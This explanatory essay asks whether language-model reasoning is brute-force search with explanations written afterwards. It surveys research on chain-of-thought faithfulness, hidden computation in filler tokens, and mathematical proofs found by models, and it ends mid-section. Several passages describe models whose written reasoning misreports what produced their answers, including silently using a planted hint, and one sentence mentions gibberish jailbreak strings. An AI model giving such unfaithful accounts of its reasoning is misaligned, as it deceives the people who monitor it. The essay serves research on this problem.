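# Is language-model reasoning brute-force search with explanations added afterwards? A comparison with human trial and error

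## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Most current chatbots run on one. Since 2024, developers have also trained these models to write out their working before they answer, sometimes at great length. The working reads much like a person's thinking. Researchers disagree about how it relates to the answer.

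On one sceptical account, a language model finds its answer by trying a great many possibilities until one fits, and its written reasoning is made up to go with that answer. These two claims need different evidence.

The *search claim* is that language models find answers by trying possibilities, with little sense of which are promising. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) made a careful version of this claim in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, suggesting that current models work in a "try-lots-of-things-till-you-get-lucky way" but allowing that this might soon change.

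The *rationalisation claim* is that a model's answer is already settled when it starts writing its reasoning, so the written reasons support the answer but did not produce it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning "often functions as a post-hoc rationalisation", though they still think it is useful for communication and for monitoring models.

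Either claim can be true without the other, which leaves four combinations:

| | The answer comes first, the reasoning after | The reasoning comes first, the answer after |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide search, little guidance** | A solver tries combinations silently until one works, then writes a neat argument for it | A solver writes down each combination while trying it, and stops at the first that works |
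| **Little or no search** | A model adds 36 and 59 partly by something like a lookup table, then describes carrying the one | A model works out the third side of a triangle, then uses it to get the perimeter |

Both examples in the bottom row come from Barez and colleagues. In the triangle problem the two short sides of a right triangle are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the hypotenuse, adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root, 13, and sums the three sides to 30 cm. It tries nothing out, and each line uses the one before. (The 5-12-13 triangle is a textbook favourite, so a model might also recall the answer and write the steps anyway. The example would then belong one cell to the left, and the text would look exactly the same.)

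The addition case comes from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it involves no search either. The model combined a stored pattern for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" with some ordinary calculation. When a user asked for its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of adding digit by digit.

Human reasoning can also fall into any of the four cells. Some researchers hold that it mostly belongs in the top left, meaning that people search first and explain later. If so, the sceptical account of language models also describes people.

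### How a model writes, and what its training rewards

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One run of the network, called a *forward pass*, turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. The intermediate numbers the network computes during a forward pass are its *activations*. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a particular piece of information from them, such as the answer the model is about to give.

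A model's *chain of thought*, or *trace*, is the text it writes between the question and its final answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought.

The mechanism is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Each forward pass takes in the text written so far, so an intermediate result such as "the hypotenuse is 13" can affect everything after it. A trace can therefore serve as scratch paper, and a longer trace also means more computation before the answer. But a single forward pass also does a lot of computation. On an easy question, it may settle the answer before the first word of the trace appears, and the trace would still read as if it had led to that answer.

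The way models are trained does not settle the question either. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing practice problems automatically, describes how it works. The training program draws a question *Q*, and the model writes several candidate solutions, *a*₁ to *a*_G. A checker *V* gives each one a reward, *r*ᵢ = *V*(*a*ᵢ), which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. The program then updates the network to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely, so over many rounds the model increasingly produces whatever passes the checker.

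In the standard form of this training, the reward "depends only on final correctness" (*F-GRPO*, 2026). The method therefore reinforces any trace that ends in a correct answer, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) states explicitly. A trace gets a reward of 1 whether it worked out the answer, justified one that was already settled, or reached it after many dead ends. Training still somewhat favours useful traces, since a model whose traces help it will be right more often and get more reward. But this doesn't guarantee that any single trace is useful, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the point in its title. Under that paper's training prompt, the model must put its reasoning in one marked block and the bare answer in another, so a checker can grade the answer without looking at the reasoning.

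### Searching with and without knowledge

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), described a problem as a test that a solution must pass and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. When candidates are built step by step, the states reachable from the starting point through allowed steps form a branching set called the *search tree*.

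*Brute-force search* tries possibilities without using any knowledge of which are promising. *Guided search*, which Newell and Simon called heuristic search, uses knowledge of what tends to work to try likely candidates early or leave unlikely ones out. *Pruning* means dropping a branch of the tree without exploring it. This saves effort, but the dropped branch may have held the solution. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence, in any solver with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next", so a solver can search and still be intelligent. On that view, a model's intelligence depends on how well it chooses what to try, and finding that it searches would settle very little.

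A model's writing fits this description. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) treats a partly written solution as a state and each continuation as a random step to a new state, with probabilities given by the model. A chain of thought is then one path through these states. Several separate attempts at the same question are several paths from the same starting state, and *backtracking* means returning to an earlier state to try a different continuation.

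Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate on each one. Researchers write *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. A person or a checker still has to identify the correct attempt.

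Guided search can take far fewer steps than repeated blind attempts. Azarmehr and colleagues give the example of a solution that needs *n* correct steps in a row, where each step has a one-half chance of being right and any wrong step makes the attempt fail. An attempt that never backtracks succeeds with probability 1/2^*n*. A solver who notices each wrong step immediately, goes back and tries again needs only 2*n* steps on average. For a twenty-step solution, an attempt without backtracking has about a one-in-a-million chance of success, while the solver who backtracks needs about forty steps on average. The saving depends on recognizing dead ends, which a blind searcher cannot do.

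A trained model almost never searches blindly, because training has shaped the odds of every token it writes. The claim that it reasons by brute-force search is therefore a matter of degree. Gowers wrote of combining "moderate mathematical ability and brute force", and doubted whether models prune their options as heavily as a good mathematician does.

### One line, two searches

The Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, illustrates the difference. A player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 4, 6 and 8, using each exactly once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Yao and colleagues (2023) used the game to test language models in *Tree of Thoughts*, and Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing it in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*.

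A state is the set of numbers still available. Each step takes two of them and puts back the result. At the start there are 6 pairs and 4 operations, so 24 possible steps. Three numbers remain, which make 3 pairs and 12 possible steps. The last two numbers allow 4 more. Counting one order per operation (8 − 6 but not 6 − 8), the tree has

(6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 paths,

the figure that Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, also give for a game with four numbers. Some of these paths repeat each other, because the two 4s are interchangeable, and a few are void because they call for division by zero.

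Suppose one solver goes through the paths in order. She takes the pairs from left to right, tries plus, minus, times and divide in that order, and puts each new result at the end of the row. She begins with 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 6, 8 and 8. None of the 48 paths from there makes 24, and neither do the 48 paths after each of 4 − 4, 4 × 4 and 4 ÷ 4. She then tries 4 + 6 = 10, and another 48 paths fail. Next she tries 6 − 4 = 2, which leaves 4, 8 and 2. She adds 4 and 8 to get 12, leaving 2 and 12. Their sum is 14 and their difference is 10, but their product is 24, which she reaches on the 243rd path.

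A second solver works backward from 24. Since 24 is 2 × 12, he sets himself a *subgoal* of making 2 from two of the numbers and 12 from the other two. There are only three ways to make the 2. If he uses 8 − 6, he has 4 and 4 left, which do not make 12. If he uses 8 ÷ 4, he has 4 and 6 left, which do not make 12 either. If he uses 6 − 4, he has 4 and 8 left, which do. He also searched and met two dead ends, but the subgoal had pruned nearly the whole tree before he began. It had also pruned some valid solutions, such as 4 × (8 − (6 − 4)).

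Both solvers can now write the same line:

(6 − 4) × (4 + 8) = 24.

The line is correct and shows why the answer is right, but it doesn't show whether its author tried 243 paths or three. Qin and colleagues produced lines like this deliberately. Their program searched for solutions and listed every state it visited. They then made a second set of training examples by cutting each successful record down to the correct path. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish, and Gowers points out that models learn from "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers".

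To tell the two solvers apart, an observer needs evidence gathered during the search. For people, this can be a *think-aloud protocol*, a record of what they say while solving the problem. For models, it can be a measurement of the activations, or a trace that includes the failed attempts, if the trace accurately records the search.

### Reasons that come after the answer

Suppose somebody asks the first solver how she did it, and she replies, "I saw that 24 is 2 times 12, so I looked for a 2 and a 12." Several terms with different meanings apply to this reply.

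*Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning written after the answer is already fixed inside the model or person. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls such an answer a "pre-committed answer". The term "post-hoc" refers only to timing. If the second solver worked everything out in his head and wrote it down a minute later, his account would be both post-hoc and true.

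*Rationalisation* means giving reasons that support a conclusion but did not produce it. The first solver's reply is a rationalisation. Its mathematics is correct, and the factors 2 and 12 justify the answer, but she did not use them to find it.

If she sincerely believes her reply, it is also *confabulation*, which means stating false facts or causes in good faith to fill a gap in an explanation. Applied to a model, the word describes the same sort of output but makes no claim about sincerity. Cox and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a trace in which the wanted answer follows from an invented false premise. They distinguish it from *non-entailment*, where the premises are all true but the answer does not follow from them. A reader can catch non-entailment by checking the logic, but needs outside knowledge to spot an invented premise.

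*Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what caused the answer. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions. First, the steps must be causally relevant. If replacing a step with its opposite doesn't change the answer, that step wasn't relevant. Second, the answer must depend on the steps. Suppose the triangle problem comes with a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint. The working above that line did not lead to the answer. Third, the account must be complete. It must disclose every factor that mattered, though it need not list every internal calculation. Fourth, the steps must be sound, meaning that they are good reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

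Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave soundness out and ask what route the information took. Write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer passes through the trace, *P* → *C* → *A*. The unfaithful alternative is a shortcut, *P* → *A*, with the trace standing beside it. They set three requirements:

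- **Sufficiency:** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. Somebody who has read the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- **Completeness:** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. Once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** *A* depends causally on *C*. Changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The line (6 − 4) × (4 + 8) = 24 is sufficient whoever wrote it, because anyone can read the solution from it, but it may not have been necessary. Necessity is the requirement that separates reasoning that produced the answer from a rationalisation. Jia and colleagues point out that reading a trace cannot establish necessity, and that an experimenter has to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

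## The case that models search widely and explain afterwards

Different people defend the two halves of this view. Gowers argues that models succeed by making many quick attempts, and his argument doesn't depend on whether their written reasoning accurately describes how they found the answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that the written reasoning need not mean anything, and he considers answering closer to recall than to search.

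### Many cheap attempts

The search claim predates current models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) examined three cases in which computers had made progress on open mathematical problems. One used an automated theorem prover, another a solver for logical formulas, and the third a language model working with other software. They called all three results "embodiments of brute force search". They also pointed out that each result was of a logically simple kind that can be established by finding a single finite object. If such an object exists, a program that generates and tests candidates will eventually find it.

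By August 2026 the models' successes were too varied for that description. Gowers wrote his post a few days after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He called the solutions "extraordinarily impressive" and stressed that models also prove difficult theorems. Still, nearly all of the most famous successes up to then were examples or counterexamples, in which a model showed that some kind of object exists by finding one. Results from the autumn of 2026 have since tested that pattern.

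Gowers doesn't think logical form explains why models do well at finding examples. Vinogradov proved that there is a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Gluskin proved that there is a positive constant *c* such that every dimension *n* has two spaces at least *cn* apart on a standard measure of distance. Both statements have the same logical form (there is a constant such that for every *n* there exist certain objects), but mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second a counterexample. So models are probably good at something else, which happens to help with finding examples.

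Models know a great deal of mathematics, so they can usually find a standard argument where one will do. They are also fast, so they can try many ideas that fail. Gowers suggested that they should therefore do well where "the best method is to try a lot of ideas", and less well where someone has to dig deeper and deeper into one problem. He then listed eight ways of finding an example and considered which would suit models.

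| Method | What the solver does | Does it suit a fast, well-read solver? |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf example | Tries the standard examples one after another | Yes |
| Standard constructions | Combines basic examples, for instance by taking products or limits | Gowers leaves this open |
| Metavariables | Leaves the object unspecified, starts proving that it works, and learns from the proof what properties it needs | Less: it takes judgement |
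| Proving the opposite | Tries to prove that no such object exists, finds a lemma that would be enough, and looks for an object that breaks the lemma | Less: it takes judgement |
| Successive approximation | Makes a guess, diagnoses what is wrong with it, and guesses again | Less: it takes judgement |
| Just-do-it proof | Builds the object bit by bit, meeting one more requirement at each stage | Yes |
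| Random example | Picks an object at random and shows that it probably works | Yes, unless the proof needs significant new ideas |
| Generic example | Shows that the objects that fail form a negligibly small set | Yes |

A solver who uses metavariables, tries to prove the opposite or works by successive approximation has to sense partway through whether the approach is getting anywhere. Gowers calls this sense a "nose", and his impression was that models didn't quite have it yet. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that looked much less promising once he had thought about them. It would also report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded encouraging at first, but not after five such reports with no obvious progress.

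Gowers gives two reasons why models might not develop a sense of which directions are promising just by getting larger. The first is that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training data contain few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions. He admits that human mathematicians don't see much of each other's dead ends either, and learn largely by doing research. Reasoning models also learn partly by doing, since reinforcement learning has them attempt many problems, so this looks like the weaker reason.

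Another argument is that a model that searches quickly gains little from ruling out unpromising paths early, and rewarding only the final answer adds no incentive to do so. Gowers suggests penalising models for exploring too many dead ends, or for taking the answer from the literature, to see whether they then learn to search more as people do.

Gowers expects that speed will eventually stop being enough, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and each step offers ten options. The full tree has 10²⁰ paths. A mathematician who can discard all but the two best options at each step has 2²⁰ paths left, or about a million. A machine that works a million times faster than she does but discards nothing can search only six steps deeper than it could at her speed, because 10⁶ is a million. If people keep an advantage anywhere, Gowers expects it to be on problems with deep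 trees and many branches. When the tree is small enough, a model can succeed without a sense of which options are promising, so its success doesn't show whether it has one.

The evidence for this picture is suggestive at best, and Gowers doesn't claim to have a scientific answer. Apart from his own conversations, he relies on how experts react to the solutions. They are often amazed at first, then decide that the approach was not so novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. This reaction shows that the models used familiar methods, but not how many they tried. Experts would react the same way to a model that was very good at choosing methods and picked the right familiar one on its second attempt. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) gives a more mixed account of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In that account, the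 AI seems to have combined a learned intuition with extensive computation, which would be guided search on a very large scale.

Testing the idea properly is hard, because a model that appears to have a deep insight may have found it in a human's work in its training data. Gowers suggests giving a set of problems designed for the purpose to weaker models that have had limited access to the mathematical literature, and looking at which ones they solve. He would accept that a model had done deep thinking of its own if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 breakthrough on the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain finite grid with no three in a line. The 2016 bound was far better than the old ones, and the method was unlike anything he had considered.

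He expects this to happen, probably "quite soon", and allows that the nose may emerge from ordinary training within a year or two. His opinion of the models had already risen that spring. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), he reported that the model had produced PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* made a fair objection when another outlet summarised his August post as saying that models are strong calculators and poor creative thinkers.

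The mathematician Terence Tao drew a related distinction in a December 2025 post, before the best-known of these results. He doubted that current tools were close to genuine general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. By this he meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might be random, rely on brute-force computation, or come from tricks in the training data. They might also be fallible, which matters less if strict checking filters out the failures. Tao compared the effect to a magic trick, which can lose its wonder once the audience learns how it works.

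Tao wrote that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but not in AI tools. His claim is weaker than Gowers's, because brute force is only one of the means to cleverness he lists. A model that recalled the right trick without searching would also count as clever. But he agrees with Gowers that a high success rate is poor evidence about the method behind it.

### Text that jogs the memory

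In Kambhampati's account, much of the trial and error happens during training, before the user asks a question. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe reinforcement learning as building the checker's verdicts into the model, which can then make better guesses without a checker.

In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati called what models do "approximate retrieval", which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The model has trained on a vast number of written solutions, and it stitches together something that resembles the relevant ones. The chain of thought helps by filling the context with text that makes a good continuation more likely. He compared it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the words hardly matter as long as they help you remember.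 He also found it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because given how developers train these models, that is much harder than guessing the solution.

Kambhampati and colleagues put the idea as an inequality. Let *T* be the task and *PA* (for "prompt augmentation") some extra text. Then for some choice of *PA*,

P(the model solves *T*, given *T* + *PA*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone).

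On this account, a reasoning model has learned to write a useful *PA* for each task. The inequality can hold even if a person can't read the *PA*. Proponents point to jailbreak research, in which strings of apparent gibberish reliably get a model to break its rules, but they call the proposal speculative.

This differs slightly from the rationalisation claim, because in approximate retrieval the text comes before the answer and may well be necessary for it, even though it doesn't work by being a good argument. *State over Tokens* (2025) allows for this by distinguishing reasoning *tokens* from reasoning *text*, which is the same tokens as an English reader understands them. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and their English meaning may be a poor guide to that state. Similarly, a knot in a handkerchief can remind its owner to buy milk, although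 nobody else could tell that from the knot.

### Training on the wrong maze

If a model relies on the meaning of its reasoning traces, then training it on traces that belong to other problems should ruin its performance. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores outward from the start. At each step, it picks the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and the estimated steps remaining. Each trace is a log with a line for every cell A\* adds to its list of cells to explore and every cell it finishes with. A program can check such a log line by line, which is nearly impossible for pages of English.

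The researchers trained small networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One network saw only mazes and solutions. Another also saw the correct A\* log for each maze, placed between the maze and the solution. A third saw the same mazes and correct solutions, but each maze came with the log of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new mazes that each network solved. Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes, and five methods generated the test mazes.

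| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The swapped logs helped about as much as the correct ones. When the researchers repeated the training on Searchformer-style mazes, which can contain loops, the networks trained on swapped logs did better on all five test sets, scoring 95.4% on the drunkard's-walk mazes against 62.1% for those trained on correct logs. None of the logs they wrote was valid for the maze they were solving, so they must have worked out the path in their activations.

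Reinforcement learning did not fix this, since the reward depended only on the path. It raised the swapped network's score on Wilson mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the network's logs stayed invalid. The network trained on correct logs for Searchformer-style mazes improved its accuracy on Wilson mazes from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid log fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

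Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and swapped logs in one training set. Accuracy dipped for the mixtures and recovered when nearly all the logs were swapped. The researchers take this to mean that consistency in the logs matters more for training a network than correctness.

The experiment shows that a trace can help even when it is unrelated to the problem, but not that correct traces have no effect in a network trained on them. On familiar Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the correct solutions from the network trained on correct logs had a fully valid log. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that this is below 100%, but correct solutions and valid logs are still closely connected. The connection was weaker on harder problems. In a separate run with less training data, only 51.8% of the correct solutions to the longest mazes had a valid log.

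The result also differs in a larger model that had already trained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on English versions of the logs. On depth-first mazes, it solved 78.2% after training on solutions only, 76.6% with swapped logs and 99.3% with correct logs. On drunkard's-walk mazes, training on solutions only worked best. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, but the swapped logs gave almost no advantage over having no logs, and the correct logs clearly helped on depth-first mazes. They suggest that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, which would explain how well it did from solutions alone.

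Kambhampati's group also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on question-answering tasks, using training examples with correct final answers but incorrect intermediate steps. These models outperformed those trained on correct steps.

### Dots instead of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the model's written reasoning with meaningless dots. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of digit groups and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries add up to 10 in both positions (1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7), so the answer is yes.

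"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes a network of 34 million parameters trained on two kinds of examples. Some had a chain of thought that listed the sums of pairs, and others had a row of dots in its place. With dots between the question and the answer, the network reached 100% on 3SUM, which asks whether any three entries in a list add up to zero, and 94% on a second task that involved matching pairs. Without dots, it failed to learn 3SUM even with five times as many training steps. The dots contain no information about the problem, but each one adds a position where the network can compute. At each dot, it can add one pair of entries and look for a third that cancels the sum. At the end, it only has to check whether any position found one.

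The skill was hard to teach. The network learned to use dots only if the written examples broke the problem into parts that it could solve in parallel. It didn't learn from examples that were more like human working, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Dots also have a theoretical limit. They add room for parallel work but don't lengthen the chain of steps that the network can take in order, because a dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so the next step can't build on it as it could on a written result. In *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reports that models did badly on questions like "When was Obama's wife born?" unless they could first write down who she was, and that dots didn't help.

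Larger models do gain from dots, although the commercial models of 2024 did not. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with no special training, only a few examples in the prompt. Adding dots or a counting sequence raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

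They also recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values, such as the two atomic numbers, from the models' activations at those positions. When they copied the activations at the dots from one question into another, the model's answer often shifted towards the answer to the first question. So a large model can do several steps of computation that don't appear in its output.

### What the sceptics concede

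Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought improve results, but the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model. She added that much of it isn't even useful, so "you can actually take it out". On this last point, the magazine cites a 2025 study of open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley, who found that 30–60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer, though many others did affect it.

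Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful reasoning. "Maybe it will," he told the magazine, but he thought the chances were "not very high". His doubt fits the maze results, where rewarding correct paths did not improve the swapped logs. His view is still a guess about large models, and every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that the newest models may not share the failures of smaller, open ones.

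Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models work. "We are in wondrous times," he said of OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem. His group's criticism also doesn't cover the instructions a model sends to other software, because that software has to be able to interpret them. The group allows that the chain of thought may sometimes be meaningful to people, but holds that this may be a coincidence, due to the human reasoning in the training data. They argue that nobody should rely on the text until there is more than circumstantial evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation.

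Brauer and colleagues have since found some evidence of that kind. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. The result covers only one model and one simple kind of problem, but in that case the model wrote out the steps as it computed them.

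## The case that the written reasoning does the work

Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, goes much further. Quanta Magazine asked him whether an OpenAI model that found a proof in May 2026 had help from outside its chain of thought, for example from Lean, a program that checks proofs. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said, adding that people don't use Lean when they reason and that OpenAI had released the chain of thought for anyone to read. He also rejected experiments by Apple in which the accuracy of reasoning models had collapsed, attributing the collapse to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

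The record of that proof gives his view some support, but theorems about what a language model can compute without writing anything down give it stronger support.

### A proof found without search software

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2*n*. Finer grids can have more. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with spacing 1/√65, where a point can have 16 neighbours at distance 1 because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős's best grids have about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to 0 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

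The model proved him wrong by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. Sawin (2026) then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that the exponent can be 1.014.

OpenAI (2026) announced that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, which nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a model many times and organises its outputs. According to OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the model received an AI-written problem statement that told it to prove or disprove the conjecture, with no credit for partial progress. People examined the answer carefully only after an AI grader had judged it very probably correct.

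There was still some selection. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model solves this one only about half the time even with the maximum token budget, according to Understanding AI's account of a chart from the company. But at that rate, five attempts would have a 97% chance of including a correct one, so repeated attempts explain little of the result. If the model found the proof by searching, it did most of the searching inside a single chain of thought.

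### What the released summary shows

The public record of that chain of thought is OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of more than 120 pages that two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. OpenAI has not released the raw trace.

The model's false starts require a little mathematics to follow. A grid point can stand for a complex number *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Among these numbers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7i, 8 − i, or a mirror image of one of them. These correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of combinations, but Erdős needed larger and larger primes, which required larger grids.

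The model kept a fixed set of *t* primes and changed the number system. Suitable systems exist for larger and larger values of a parameter *f*. In each, every prime splits into *f* pairs, and choosing one member of each pair gives 2^(*tf*) combinations. Many combinations don't correspond to an actual number, but all of them fall into at most *H*^*f* classes, for some constant *H*, and two combinations from the same class can together produce a usable number. That leaves at least (2^*t*/*H*)^*f* directions in which a point can have a neighbour at distance 1. If 2^*t* is greater than *H*, this grows exponentially with *f*. The number of points, *n*, also grows at most exponentially, so the gain is a fixed power of *n*.

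In the summary, the model first looks for loopholes in the wording and tries to combine copies of Erdős's grid. On page 8 it considers a prime that splits into many factors, but a rough count gives more unit distances than a known upper limit allows. It writes "That cannot be right" and assumes that something it has overlooked must reduce the count. On page 28 it returns to the idea, makes a new estimate and finds the gain too small. On page 39, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", it assumes that the numbers it needs exist and finds that the conjecture would then be false.

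Two later corrections are easy to follow. On page 41 the model rejects two combinations from the same class because the number they produce need not have size 1 and so may not give a step of length 1. By page 52 it is dividing that number by its complex conjugate, which always gives a number of size 1. On page 57 it notes that it may have been making its choices in the wrong order. If it fixed the primes first and then built a number system in which they all split, *H* would outgrow 2^*t*. It could instead build the number system first and then choose enough primes. These might be enormous, which would make δ smaller, but any positive δ refutes the conjecture.

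*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, simplifies the model's proof and includes comments from its authors, among them Arul Shankar and Gowers. Shankar observed that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the paragraph on page 39, then worked towards the proof quite methodically. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores less efficiently than people do, but he allowed that a lot of "actual thought" might be going on behind each written step.

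In this record, later steps use the results of earlier ones, including the failures, as one would expect if the written reasoning led to the proof. The model also drops the right idea twice, which would be odd in a text written to justify an answer it already had. However, the people who rewrote the trace knew how it ended, and outsiders can't tell what they left out or smoothed over.

One odd choice in the proof fits well with the summary of the model's reasoning. The construction uses a prime number as a parameter, and the model chose 3, although 2 would have been slightly simpler. Alon and colleagues found the reason unclear. In the summary, the model is still working with 2 on page 117 and switches to 3 on page 119 to avoid some technical nuisances. Even this is weak evidence, because the model's final answer, which OpenAI printed word for word, includes much the same reason in brackets,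 and the rewriters could have copied it into the summary.

### Why one pass may not be enough

The theoretical argument doesn't depend on any particular trace. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks made of stacked layers. Each layer updates the activations at every position in the text at once, using the output of the layer below at that position and earlier ones. A longer text adds positions, as the dots did, but not layers. So if each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, a single forward pass can complete only a limited number of steps.

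Writing a token removes this limit. The next pass takes the token in at the bottom layer, so a result that first appeared at the top can go through the whole stack again. Later passes can also use the activations from earlier passes, but each layer receives only what the layer below it produced, so only the written token can carry a result from the top back to the bottom.

Suppose a model has to track the order of five cups in a row through a list of *n* swaps, each involving two cups. If it writes down the current order after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. To give the final order immediately, it must combine all *n* swaps within its layers.

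### What Merrill and Sabharwal proved

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out how much difference the written steps make. They treat a problem as a yes-or-no question about an input of length *n*, such as whether the red cup ends up first.

They had already shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. If a standard conjecture holds, TC⁰ does not include the problem of simulating some *finite automata*, which are machines that move between a fixed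 number of states as they read their input. The cups are one of these automata, with 120 states.

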